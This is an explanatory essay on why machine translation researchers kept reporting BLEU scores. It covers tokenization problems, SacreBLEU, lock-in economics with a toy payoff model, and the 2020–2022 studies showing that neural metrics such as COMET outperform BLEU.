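| Processing before scoring | Japanese–English BLEU | Japanese–English chrF | Chinese–English BLEU | Chinese–English chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 0.536 | 36.6 | 0.653 |
| Lowercasing | 26.9 | 0.549 | 38.2 | 0.664 |
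| Uniform punctuation | 25.5 | 0.537 | 37.8 | 0.657 |
| Tokenization | 26.7 | 0.541 | 37.1 | 0.653 |
| Tokenization and uniform punctuation | 26.8 | 0.541 | 38.5 | 0.659 |
| The same with more aggressive splitting | 27.8 | 0.541 | 39.5 | 0.659 |

Tohoku-AIP-NTT's Japanese-to-English output scores 27.8 BLEU with aggressive tokenization. Comparing that score with NiuTrans's unprocessed 26.6 would change which system ranks first. Tokenization barely affects chrF, which does not depend on word boundaries.

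When a paper copies scores, differences in the systems' training data also affect the comparison. Marie and colleagues trained several English-to-German systems that differed only in the maximum length of the sentence pairs in their training data. BLEU was 30.9 with a limit of 120 tokens and 26.6 with a limit of 60. Papers seldom mention this kind of filtering because it is so routine. A researcher who copies a rival's score may therefore credit a new method with a gain that comes from the rival's system having been trained on shorter sentences.

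Machine Translation Weekly (2021), a blog by the researcher Jindřich Libovický, points out that many teams publish their code, and that a reader could often recover such details from the training scripts. That would help someone reproduce a result, but researchers must still check the details before they publish a comparison. In 2019 and 2020, 38 of the 218 papers in the survey had every fault: they relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores, did not use the standard scoring tool, and compared systems trained or tested on different data.

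### SacreBLEU repairs the old metric

The standard scoring tool was a response to the confusion over tokenization. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one online translation service in twelve language directions under several common settings. The scores for a single direction typically varied by about one point, though those for German to English ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in both the output and the reference, an easy mistake, had an even larger effect, raising the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4.

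Published papers often gave too little detail for readers to correct for this. Post tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used and could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The name of a test set could also be ambiguous. Two versions of the popular 2014 English-to-German set circulated, one with 2,737 sentences and the other with 3,004, and many researchers did not know there were two.

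Post's tool, SacreBLEU, makes most of these decisions for the user. It downloads the test set and its references, accepts the system's output as ordinary text, and applies the tokenization that WMT uses. It then prints a line recording every setting. Authors can paste this line into their papers, and scores with the same line are comparable.

Post acknowledged that BLEU had many weaknesses but set them aside to deal with how researchers reported it. He took as his model the field of automatic parsing, the analysis of sentences into grammatical parts. Researchers there could compare results across nearly thirty years on a metric called PARSEVAL because they all used the same program to compute it. Post admired that community for keeping one metric consistent, and he recommended WMT's settings partly because they would keep new scores compatible with old ones.

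The tool could not raise BLEU's share of papers, which was already near 99%. It also did not cause the bad habits in the survey, since the copying of scores and the decline in significance testing both began before 2018. Uptake was slow, even though the tool was free and required no change of metric. Marie and colleagues found it still far from widely adopted in 2020, and some authors who did use it compared its scores with scores from other programs or left out the line of settings.

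SacreBLEU did, however, strengthen the case for staying with BLEU. Marie and colleagues suspected that researchers kept using BLEU largely to compare their results with earlier work, and argued that this comparability was an illusion. Scores from papers that use SacreBLEU correctly are comparable, so a researcher who drops BLEU now loses a useful comparison with those papers. In 2020 the organizers of WMT's metrics task, whose purpose is to find better metrics, adopted SacreBLEU as their scorer for BLEU, TER and chrF. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which describes a faster BLEU program for use during training, still calls SacreBLEU the "gold standard" for scores in publications, seven years after SacreBLEU's release.

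However, SacreBLEU has included chrF from the beginning, and users can get a chrF score by adding one option to the command. The share of papers that relied on BLEU alone in 2019 and 2020 was still above the average for the decade, which suggests that inconvenience was not the main obstacle to reporting both. On balance, standardization probably helped BLEU a little, because it removed the fault that was easiest to fix without improving BLEU's poor agreement with human judgment.

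Marie and colleagues called SacreBLEU "a patch" and wanted reviewers to enforce broader rules. They proposed giving each paper up to four points, one each for using a human evaluation or a metric that agrees better with people than BLEU does, testing significance, avoiding copied scores or making sure they are comparable, and comparing systems on identical data. The average score across all 769 papers fell over the decade, though it rose slightly in 2020, which Machine Translation Weekly connects with a revived debate about metrics. The 2021 ACL conference, part of the series whose papers they had graded, gave their study an outstanding paper award.

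## Why researchers went on reporting BLEU

Marie and colleagues counted which metrics translation researchers reported, but did not ask them why. They could only "assume" that researchers ignored newer metrics to keep their results comparable with earlier work, or because a difference in BLEU seemed easier to interpret. The closest direct evidence comes from a survey of practitioners in a neighboring field, natural language generation, which builds programs that write text. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022) found that half of them considered automatic metrics reliable and that existing practice influenced many people's choice of metric. It too could only conjecture about the reasons, suggesting that new metrics may be hard to develop, that audiences may expect the old ones, and that the old ones make it easy to compare results with earlier papers.

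Translation researchers' behavior is a better guide to why they went on reporting BLEU than guesses about their motives. They kept BLEU, and most of them reported no other metric. Several popular explanations account for why they kept it but not for why most reported it alone.

### Comparability with earlier papers

BLEU seems to let readers compare a new system with those in older papers, though differences in tokenization often made such comparisons worthless. In October 2017, the BLEU script in Moses, a translation toolkit, began displaying a warning that its scores were "unlikely to be reproducible from your paper or consistent across research groups". Marie and colleagues found that researchers often used the script anyway. Anyone who copies another system's score also can't test whether the difference is statistically significant, because the test requires that system's translations.

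Researchers may still have valued the comparison, but this explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because BLEU's share was already close to 99% before copying became common. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores and 82.1% relied on BLEU alone, so at least 42% relied on BLEU alone without copying anything. Those researchers had presumably run the competing systems themselves and could have scored all the output with chrF as well.

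Comparability explains more about the authors who copied scores from earlier papers. If a paper compares its system with five others whose papers gave only BLEU scores, the author can compute chrF only for the new system, so a chrF column would have five blanks. This may be partly why TER and METEOR became less common in translation papers as copying spread.

A shared metric also has value, as fields without one show. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Papers in that field split the same data into training and test sets in different ways and report different metrics. In one case, the same methods changed places in the ranking when the metric changed. Researchers there tend to find a setup that suits their model, perhaps without realizing it. If every translation group had chosen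 its own metric from 108, the literature might have been even harder to interpret than it was. This is a good reason for every paper to report one shared metric, though papers can add a second without losing that benefit.

### What reviewers asked for

Marie and colleagues mention that reviewers may ask authors to add BLEU scores or even to drop other metrics. They cite a public collection of reviews from the 2017 ACL conference, in which one reviewer was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported METEOR but not BLEU. The suspicion had some basis, because an author who leaves out the usual metric may be hiding a bad score, and a reviewer cannot easily tell that author from one who thinks METEOR is better.

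Reviewers also used BLEU to judge whether an experiment was up to date. One reviewer of a translation paper published in 2017 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, pointed out that another system scored 4 to 7 BLEU points higher on the same test data. The reviewer inferred that the paper had improved a weak system and that the method might not help a strong one. This reasonable objection was possible because both papers had reported BLEU.

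Two reviews show that the risk existed but not how common it was. Dehghani and colleagues argue that every machine learning researcher will eventually be told that a method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset", and that researchers therefore drift toward safe choices. They suggest that reviewers may ask for an established benchmark whether or not it suits the paper. Their main example is GLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tests. They found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models reported GLUE. Seven of the eight tests require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which favors some model designs over others.

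The GLUE count shows how uniform the practice was, but not that reviewers caused it. Authors may have found GLUE useful, or papers may have become famous partly because they did well on it.

In machine translation, fear of reviewers is a convincing explanation for why researchers kept reporting BLEU, but a much weaker one for why they reported only BLEU. Reporting both BLEU and METEOR would have satisfied a reviewer who was suspicious of a missing BLEU score. Fear of reviewers could explain leaving out other metrics only if reviewers often objected to extra metrics, and the published comment is about a missing BLEU score.

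### Cost and familiarity

Post called BLEU "fast and cheap", and ease of computation is probably the most common explanation for its success. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) also mentions BLEU's simplicity and intuitive scores, but puts more emphasis on the claim that it correlates highly with human judgment. Ease of computation explains why researchers preferred BLEU to human evaluation, but not why they preferred it to chrF, which was just as easy to compute and came in the same free program.

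Familiarity with BLEU is harder to dismiss as a reason for reporting it. Researchers had seen so many BLEU scores that a gain of one point seemed to mean something, whereas few readers would have known how to interpret a rise in chrF from 0.52 to 0.53. Their sense of what a BLEU point meant was partly an illusion, but it could still guide their decisions. It was also hard to correct, because readers could develop a feel for chrF only if papers reported it.

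The obvious way to teach researchers to use a newer metric would have been to report it alongside BLEU for a few years. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* reports that many practitioners in natural language generation believed that more metrics were better, and one remarked that "they all have issues". Translation researchers instead moved toward reporting fewer metrics.

### Too many candidates

Researchers who wanted to report a second metric alongside BLEU had many to choose from. *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017) compared 14 metrics from eight research groups, along with seven standard ones that included BLEU. If ten groups had each adopted a different new metric, none could have compared its new scores with the others'.

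*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) describes three ways to settle on a standard. The parties can negotiate before anyone commits, as standards committees do. One party can commit first and hope the others follow. Or the parties can negotiate while each remains free to commit first. DARPA had taken the lead with BLEU in 2002, but the metric it chose later, the human-assisted form of TER, was too slow for everyday experiments. A conference could have acted as the committee by asking every author to report the same second metric.

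The lack of an agreed successor to BLEU probably slowed the adoption of new metrics. But it does not explain why researchers stopped reporting TER and METEOR, which already had users and were the natural choices for a second metric alongside BLEU.

### Was BLEU good enough?

The simplest defense of the researchers is that BLEU worked. Reiter (2018) examined this defense in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, using a method from medicine. Medical researchers sometimes judge an AIDS drug by how much it lowers the amount of virus in the body, rather than by whether patients live longer or better. Such a substitute is useful only if studies show that it predicts the outcome people care about. Reiter asked whether studies had shown this for BLEU.

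He searched the titles in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, and kept studies that correlated standard BLEU scores with human evaluations of at least five systems or five texts. This left 34 papers with 284 correlations. He called a correlation high if it was at least 0.85, medium if between 0.70 and 0.85, and low if between 0 and 0.70. He took these thresholds from researchers studying cancer treatments, who had adapted them from a German institute that assesses medical care.

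Most of BLEU's correlations with human judgments were medium or high when it compared whole translation systems, but they were poor for individual texts and for natural language generation. Even for whole systems, the correlations varied widely between similar tests, such as ten years of WMT contests on news translation between German and English.

| Year | German to English | English to German |
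|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Fourteen of the 20 correlations are below 0.70. In 2009, the English-to-German systems with higher BLEU scores tended to get worse human rankings. The figures up to 2013 compare only the order of the systems. The later ones are Pearson correlations, which a single very bad system can inflate, so the apparent improvement over time is uncertain.

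Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU for its original purpose, helping developers sort good ideas from bad ones as they worked. It did not support using BLEU on individual texts, outside translation, or as the main evidence in a published paper that a method works. A developer misled by one BLEU score will probably find out in a later experiment, but a reader of the paper may have no other evidence.

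Reiter had other reasons for caution. None of the studies measured how a system affected people who used it in practice. Only one compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task, and all its correlations were low or negative. Many papers did not describe how the systems they tested worked, so he could not check the old complaint that BLEU favored some technologies. This worried him because neural networks were then replacing statistical systems.

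The review therefore partly supports using BLEU while developing systems, but not as the only metric in a paper. Reiter looked at no other metric, so the review doesn't show whether another would have done better.

Two years later, in the blog post *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?*, Reiter (2020) considered whether this evidence might itself explain BLEU's dominance. Researchers knew roughly when BLEU could be trusted, and no newer metric had been tested in hundreds of comparisons. That would create what he called a "chicken and egg" problem, in which a metric needs users to build up evidence and needs evidence to attract users. New metrics may even have widened the gap in evidence, because a paper that proposes one usually also tests BLEU, which adds to BLEU's record.

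But Reiter did not believe that evidence was the real reason. Many researchers used BLEU where the evidence was against it, including for German and English. In research on automatic summaries, a similar score called ROUGE was just as dominant, with much weaker evidence. The chicken-and-egg problem was also less severe in translation than it sounds, because WMT tested new metrics on human-rated translations every year, whether or not any paper used them.

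### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a standard persists because each user would lose by switching alone, even if all would gain by switching together. Economists' best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985) used it in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* to show how an early accident can decide which standard wins.

At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 typewriters with the QWERTY layout, and rival machines soon offered others. One rival, the "Ideal" keyboard, put in its main row ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David gave three reasons:

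- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and typists' skills were worth more if offices had matching machines.
- **Economies of scale.** Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to the next buyer, and each new machine made the layout more attractive to the next student.
- **Quasi-irreversible investment.** Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily relearn them, so the machines adapted to the typists.

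The economist W. Brian Arthur had worked out the general logic in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In his model, people choose between technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. He showed that early chance events need not average out and can determine which technology takes the market. David illustrated this with an urn of colored balls. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same color, which makes that color more likely next time. If the feedback is strong enough, one color will eventually make up almost the whole urn, but nobody can predict which. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that Arthur's better-known 1989 article uses the same mechanism, with positive feedback magnifying small early differences in market share.

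Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, point out that when a transition has to be gradual, the people who switch first suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. The first translation group to abandon BLEU would be unable to compare its results with those in almost any other paper, while the last would lose hardly anything, so every group has a reason to wait.

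BLEU's early history fits this account well. It was the first metric of its kind to win official backing, and it kept its lead over a NIST variant that agreed better with ratings of adequacy. David's third condition fits less well, because a typist needs weeks of practice to learn a new layout, while a researcher needs only one extra option in a command to get a chrF score. But researchers could not easily rescore older systems, since old papers contained BLEU scores and usually not the translations behind them.

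The keyboard story is disputed. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, reviews how the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis questioned both its accuracy and the theory built on it. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also blame David's article for spreading misconceptions. In a 2009 laboratory experiment quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. This criticism is a reason to doubt that a head start alone can keep an inferior standard in place when users have much to gain by leaving. It is not evidence that BLEU is a good metric, because researchers could test metrics directly against human judgment.

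If shared measures attract users in this way, researchers in other areas of machine learning should also concentrate on a few benchmarks. Koch, Denton and colleagues tested this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using 26,691 papers from a public catalog, divided into 133 research tasks such as facial recognition. For each task, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. A task with five datasets would score 0.60 if one accounted for 68% of uses and the others for 8% each.

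By 2020 the median task scored 0.60, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate a rise of 0.113 since 2015. *DataFinder* (2023), which analyzed a separate collection of 17,495 papers, found that in every field more than half of the papers with a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular datasets. In robotics, nearly half used the same dataset, KITTI.

These studies offer indirect evidence that translation research may not have been unusual in keeping BLEU. They measure the use of datasets rather than metrics, and some datasets may be popular because they are good. Koch and colleagues also found a weaker trend toward concentration in language research than elsewhere, and whether they found any increase there depended on how they set up their model. Work on the median task was still spread over several datasets, whereas nearly every translation paper used BLEU.

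### A toy model of an author's choice

A small invented model can show how far lock-in explains the two habits. Suppose an author can report BLEU alone, a new metric alone, or both. Let s be the share of other papers that use BLEU, and assume that the rest use the new metric. The author's payoffs are:

- BLEU alone: b·s
- New metric alone: v + b(1 − s) − r
- Both: v + b − c

Here b is the value of being comparable with every other paper, v is what the author personally gains from measuring quality better, r is the risk of annoying a reviewer by leaving out BLEU, and c is the extra work of reporting a second metric. We set b = 3 and s = 0.99, which is close to the real share.

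| Report | Payoff if v = 1 | Payoff if v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU alone | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| New metric alone | 1.03 − r | 0.03 − r |
| Both | 4 − c | 3 − c |

If authors cannot report both metrics and v = 1, an author who switches alone drops from 2.97 to 1.03 or less. If everyone switched together, each would get 4, assuming reviewers stopped objecting. An author gains by switching only if s is below (v + b − r)/2b, which is two thirds when r is 0 and one half when r is 1, so at least a third of the field would have to leave BLEU before the next author had a reason to follow. The online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes staying put in this kind of lock-in as a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by moving alone, but not a Pareto-efficient one, since a joint move could leave some better off and nobody worse off.

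The result changes if an author can report both metrics, because reporting both beats BLEU alone whenever c is less than v + b(1 − s). With v = 1, that threshold is 1.03, so an author would add the new metric unless the burden of doing so exceeded about a third of the value of comparability. Reporting both keeps the results comparable, avoids the risk with the suspicious reviewer, and doesn't require anyone else to switch. If v is 0, the threshold falls to 0.03, and almost any inconvenience, such as an extra table column or a paragraph explaining why two scores disagree, is enough to stop the author.

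The numbers are arbitrary, but the comparison suggests why most authors reported only BLEU. Adding chrF took very little work for authors who had all the translations, yet most still did not do it. Lock-in explains why they kept BLEU, but v must also have been close to zero for most of them, or they would have reported other metrics alongside it. An author who supplied better measurement gained almost nothing from it, even though it helped the field as a whole.

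### Why better measurement was worth so little to authors

Many authors may have had more to lose than to gain by reporting a second metric. Someone whose system is one BLEU point ahead already has a result to publish. Showing the same improvement on a second metric would make the paper slightly more convincing, but failing to show it would cast doubt on the result. That failure is fairly likely, because part of the gain from tuning a system to BLEU doesn't carry over to other metrics.

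In 2020, Reiter suggested that researchers cared less about how useful a system was than about having a "scoring function" that let them publish paper after paper about a 1% improvement. In his account, they treated the metric like the score in a computer game and tried to win under the rules they were given. The first plausible scoring rule would then stick, and established players would resist a more realistic one because they had spent years mastering the old one. Reiter suspected "a lot of truth" in this, but he offered it as an opinion and had no data on researchers' motives.

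The early persistence of BLEU cannot confirm his view, because lock-in would also have kept the first standard in use. The two explanations differ on whether researchers would report a second metric alongside BLEU. If they wanted better measurement but feared losing comparability, they would have added one once doing so took almost no extra work. They would not have bothered if they mainly wanted a winning score, and this is closer to what happened.

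Evidence from other benchmarks shows what established researchers could lose if the metric changed. When Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, by averaging only four tests at a time, the 70 possible selections produced six different winners. They also describe how researchers accumulate tricks that work on one benchmark, so that papers now refer to "standard GLUE tricks". A new metric would make some of those tricks useless. Koch and colleagues add that a good result on a recognizable benchmark gives a paper legitimacy, which matters to researchers whether or not the benchmark measures the right thing.

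Researchers could go on reporting only BLEU in good faith. A doctoral student with a deadline could believe that chrF was the better metric and still leave it out, because no reviewer would ask for it. In the toy model, reviewers could change that decision by marking down papers that reported only BLEU. With a penalty of p, authors would do better to report both metrics whenever c was less than v + b(1 − s) + p. Even if authors did not care about better measurement (v = 0), a penalty of only 0.5 would raise the threshold from 0.03 to 0.53, and they would add a second metric. The four-point score that Marie and colleagues proposed in 2021 would have created such a penalty if reviewers used it.

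## 2020 to 2022: the evidence that led metric specialists to reject BLEU

Translation researchers had criticized BLEU for years, but even its sharpest critics in 2006 accepted it for many uses. By December 2022, the organizers of WMT's metrics task were telling the field to stop using it. By then, neural metrics had become much better than BLEU at predicting human judgments, and the specialists had changed how they collected those judgments and how they compared metrics with them.

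### How COMET scores a translation

The specialists most often recommended replacing BLEU with COMET, a metric that researchers at the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020. BLEU compares the machine translation only with the reference translation, while COMET also uses the source sentence.

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words in text from many languages. The model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. COMET averages these lists into one list each for the source sentence, the machine translation and the reference. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists even when they share few words, so a good paraphrase of the reference can still score well.

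Let s, h and r be the lists for the source, the machine translation and the reference. COMET joins six lists together and feeds them to a small neural network:

h, r, h ⊙ s, h ⊙ r, |h − s|, |h − r|

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The last two items are the sizes of the differences between matching entries. If h begins 0.8, 0.1 and r begins 0.7, 0.3, then |h − r| begins 0.1, 0.2. The network turns all these numbers into one quality score. Its developers train it on translations that people have rated, adjusting both the network and XLM-RoBERTa to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and human scores.

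What COMET learns depends on the ratings. Rei and colleagues trained one version on 173,000 translations, using the amount of editing each had needed, and another on 12,000 customer-support messages in which annotators had marked errors. A third version learned from pairs of translations that WMT's judges had rated differently. Training moved the better translation's list closer to those of the source and the reference than the worse translation's list. If d₁ and d₂ are a translation's distances from the source and the reference, this version computes:

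score = 1 / (1 + f), where f = 2d₁d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

A translation at distances of 1 and 3 has f = 1.5 and scores 0.4. A perfect match would score 1.

Rei and colleagues tested the metrics on pairs of translations from WMT's 2019 contest. In 71% of the English-to-German pairs, the third version of COMET gave the higher score to the translation that people preferred, compared with 66% for chrF and 62% for BLEU. For German to English, the figures were 60%, 56% and 53%. COMET was still unreliable on single sentences, but BLEU was barely better than chance for German to English.

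### Why neural metrics became practical around 2020

Researchers had tried training metrics on human ratings before. COMET took its method of combining sentence embeddings from one such metric, RUSE (2018). Unlike those earlier researchers, COMET's developers could start from a multilingual model that already represented meaning well, XLM-RoBERTa, which appeared only in 2019. By contrast, the first version of BLEURT, a neural metric that Google released in 2020, used an English-only model, so it was designed only for translations into English.

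Pretraining also greatly reduces the number of ratings a metric needs. The version of COMET trained on 12,000 support messages, all translated out of English, still beat BLEU on all seven language pairs into English in the 2019 data. A network without pretraining could hardly have learned to compare meanings across languages from so few examples.

The ratings came largely from WMT, which had collected scores from 0 to 100 for its contests every year since 2017. Training was also feasible for a university group, as Rei and colleagues used a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

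### How often a BLEU gain matched a human-judged gain

In June 2020, three months before the COMET paper, Mathur and colleagues at the University of Melbourne published their study of outliers, the unusually good or bad systems that inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings. To avoid removing data points just because they were inconvenient, they identified outliers from the human ratings alone, using medians, which one extreme value barely affects.

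Suppose four systems have ratings of 82, 76, 71 and 20. The median is 73.5, and the ratings lie 8.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 53.5 points from it. The median of these distances is 5.5, which the method multiplies by 1.483 to get a unit of about 8.2. The worst system is 6.6 units below the median, beyond the cutoff of 2.5, so it counts as an outlier. A test based on the ordinary standard deviation would miss this system, because its low rating raises the standard deviation to 28.5, which puts it only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

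In WMT's 2019 contest, two of the 22 English-to-German systems were outliers. Removing them changed the metrics' correlations with human ratings as follows.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| YiSi-1 (neural) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ESIM (neural) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 (neural, no reference) | 0.92 | −0.01 |

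Including the outliers could lead a reader to conclude that BLEU was almost as good as the best neural metrics, but removing them shows a clear gap. YiSi-2 had scored one very bad system below the rest, but its scores for the other systems had no relation to their quality. For some other language pairs, the outliers made little difference.

For each of the 1,362 pairs of systems in the 2019 data, Mathur and colleagues then checked whether the difference was statistically significant, both in BLEU and in the human ratings. Most published papers reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but gains of that size matched a real improvement in the human ratings only about half the time. Even when BLEU scores were three to five points apart, people rated about a quarter of the pairs as similar in quality. Human judges also found a significant difference in half of the pairs where BLEU showed none.

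Some of these disagreements may come from the human ratings, since a small sample of noisy ratings can fail to detect a real difference. But a conference could not solve the problem by requiring larger gains, because a threshold high enough to exclude most false improvements would also exclude nearly all real ones.

The neural metrics and chrF made fewer errors, and the differences they missed were usually smaller. Mathur and colleagues therefore advised researchers to replace BLEU and TER with chrF, YiSi-1 or ESIM, and to support any important claim with human evaluation. Mathur had co-developed ESIM, but others had developed chrF and YiSi-1.

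### Microsoft's comparison of twelve metrics

The 2019 contest had about 230 systems. In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues published results based on 4,380 systems and 2.3 million human ratings of single sentences. Microsoft had collected the data between mid-2018 and early 2021, covering 101 languages and 232 translation directions. WMT's 2020 metrics data had 184 systems and 0.4 million ratings, according to a 2022 lecture by Kocmi.

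Microsoft usually compared two to four systems at a time, on about 500 sentences. Each annotator rated the same sentences from every system, so no system could benefit from easier texts or a more generous judge. The annotators were paid bilingual speakers who saw the source text but no reference, so they could not reward a translation merely for resembling one.

The table gives each metric's pairwise accuracy as a percentage. The second column leaves out pairs whose human ratings did not differ significantly. The last two columns come from a separate test of BLEU's influence on Microsoft's own development.

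| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 significant pairs | Old and new Microsoft models | Microsoft and outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 98.1 | 98.4 |
| COMET-src (no reference) | 83.2 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| Prism | 80.6 | 94.5 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| BLEURT | 80.0 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 78.7 | 92.9 | 98.8 | 92.3 |
| BERTScore | 78.3 | 92.2 | 98.8 | 91.5 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 98.1 | 91.5 |
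| TER | 75.6 | 89.2 | 95.7 | 91.5 |
| CharacTER | 74.9 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 89.8 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 99.4 | 90.7 |
| Prism-src (no reference) | 73.4 | 85.3 | 96.9 | 92.7 |
| EED | 68.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.0 |

BLEU came tenth of twelve. On the significant pairs, it was wrong 11.8% of the time and COMET 3.5%, so switching to COMET would cut a researcher's mistakes by about 70%. In half of BLEU's mistakes on these pairs, the system that people liked less led by at least 1.3 BLEU points, a margin many researchers would have considered safe.

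COMET was trained on WMT's ratings of news translations, so it might have had an unfair advantage on similar material. Kocmi and colleagues excluded all comparisons that used WMT test sets from 2015 to 2020 and looked separately at news translations into languages that WMT's judges had never rated. On those news translations, COMET's accuracy was 97.3% and BLEU's was 89.9%. On translations of parliamentary discussions, COMET scored 93.6% and BLEU 61.5%, though this test included just 78 pairs.

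The last two columns test whether BLEU had led Microsoft to discard good models. Developers had dropped new models that lowered BLEU, so the models that reached human judges were mostly ones on which BLEU and the judges could agree. BLEU is therefore the most accurate metric in the third column, at 99.4%. In the fourth column, where BLEU had not preselected the pairs, its accuracy falls to 90.7% and the two versions of COMET lead. One would expect this pattern if developers had discarded models that people would have preferred, but only human ratings of those models could settle the question. As Kocmi and colleagues acknowledged, the evidence is indirect, since the preselected pairs may have been easy for every metric.

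Kocmi and colleagues recommended that researchers use COMET as the main metric and a string-based one such as chrF as a secondary check, and that they not use BLEU at all. They also recommended testing for statistical significance and publishing systems' translations, so that others could compute new scores later instead of copying old ones. They considered having each group choose its own neural metric in advance, which would have reduced the risk from any one metric's faults, but rejected the idea because groups might choose whichever metric favored their results.

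### Expert ratings change the ranking

All these comparisons use human ratings as the ground truth. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) had already questioned ratings by crowd workers, who are hired online and have no training in translation, because the studies that supported using them had tested older, weaker systems.

*Experts, Errors, and Context*, a Google study from April 2021, compared WMT's ratings with those of professional translators. The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a procedure in which they mark individual errors instead of giving an overall grade. They highlighted up to five errors per segment, usually a sentence, and labeled each with a category and a severity. Errors added points to a segment's score, so lower scores were better. A major error, which could mislead the reader, added 5 points,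 a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyze scored 25. A segment with one major mistranslation, two awkward phrases and a misplaced comma would score 7.1.

For each language pair, six professionals marked ten translations of WMT's 2020 test sets, with three of them marking each segment. A separate group of professionals graded the same translations from 0 to 6. The table shows the nine Chinese-to-English translations that WMT's crowd workers had also rated.

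| Translation | WMT crowd rank | Professionals' grade (0–6) | MQM error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 9 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| WeChat | 3 | 4.02 | 5.13 |
| Tencent | 4 | 3.99 | 5.19 |
| OPPO | 7 | 3.99 | 5.20 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3.97 | 5.41 |
| DiDi | 2 | 3.95 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

Crowd workers ranked the human translation last, while the professionals ranked it first by a wide margin. The crowd and MQM rankings agree on 18 of the 36 possible pairs of translations, no better than chance, and on 18 of 28 when the human translation is excluded. The professionals' simple grades produce almost the same order as MQM, so the raters' expertise probably affected the ranking more than the error-marking procedure did.

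Within months, WMT's *Shared Task* (2021), the call for that year's metrics, cited these results as the reason for judging metrics by MQM. Google and Unbabel paid for the new ratings, which covered English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021) argued that WMT could no longer use non-expert ratings as the standard, since many of the metrics being judged were already more reliable than those ratings.

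### "Stop Using BLEU"

In the 2021 results, eight metrics tied for first place on pairwise accuracy, including chrF but not COMET. The results covered only three language pairs, too few to separate the leading metrics.

The organizers changed their method for ranking metrics in 2022. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) ranked 20 metrics on 201 tasks, each a combination of language pair, type of text, level of detail and statistical measure. Metrics that did not differ significantly on a task shared a rank. Each metric's final score was a weighted average of its ranks, with pairwise accuracy across all three language pairs counting for a quarter.

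| Place | Metric | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MetricX XXL | 1.20 |
| 2 | COMET-22 | 1.32 |
| 3 | UniTE | 1.86 |
| 4 | BLEURT-20 | 1.91 |
| 5 | COMET-20 | 2.36 |
| 16 | chrF | 4.70 |
| 17 | F101spBLEU (a BLEU variant) | 4.97 |
| 19 | BLEU | 5.31 |
| 20 | REUSE (no reference) | 6.69 |

BLEU ranked last among the metrics that use a reference. The neural metrics also led on all four types of text (news, social media, conversation and e-commerce), which eased the worry that they worked only on the news articles that dominated their training data. The paper's subtitle was "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust".

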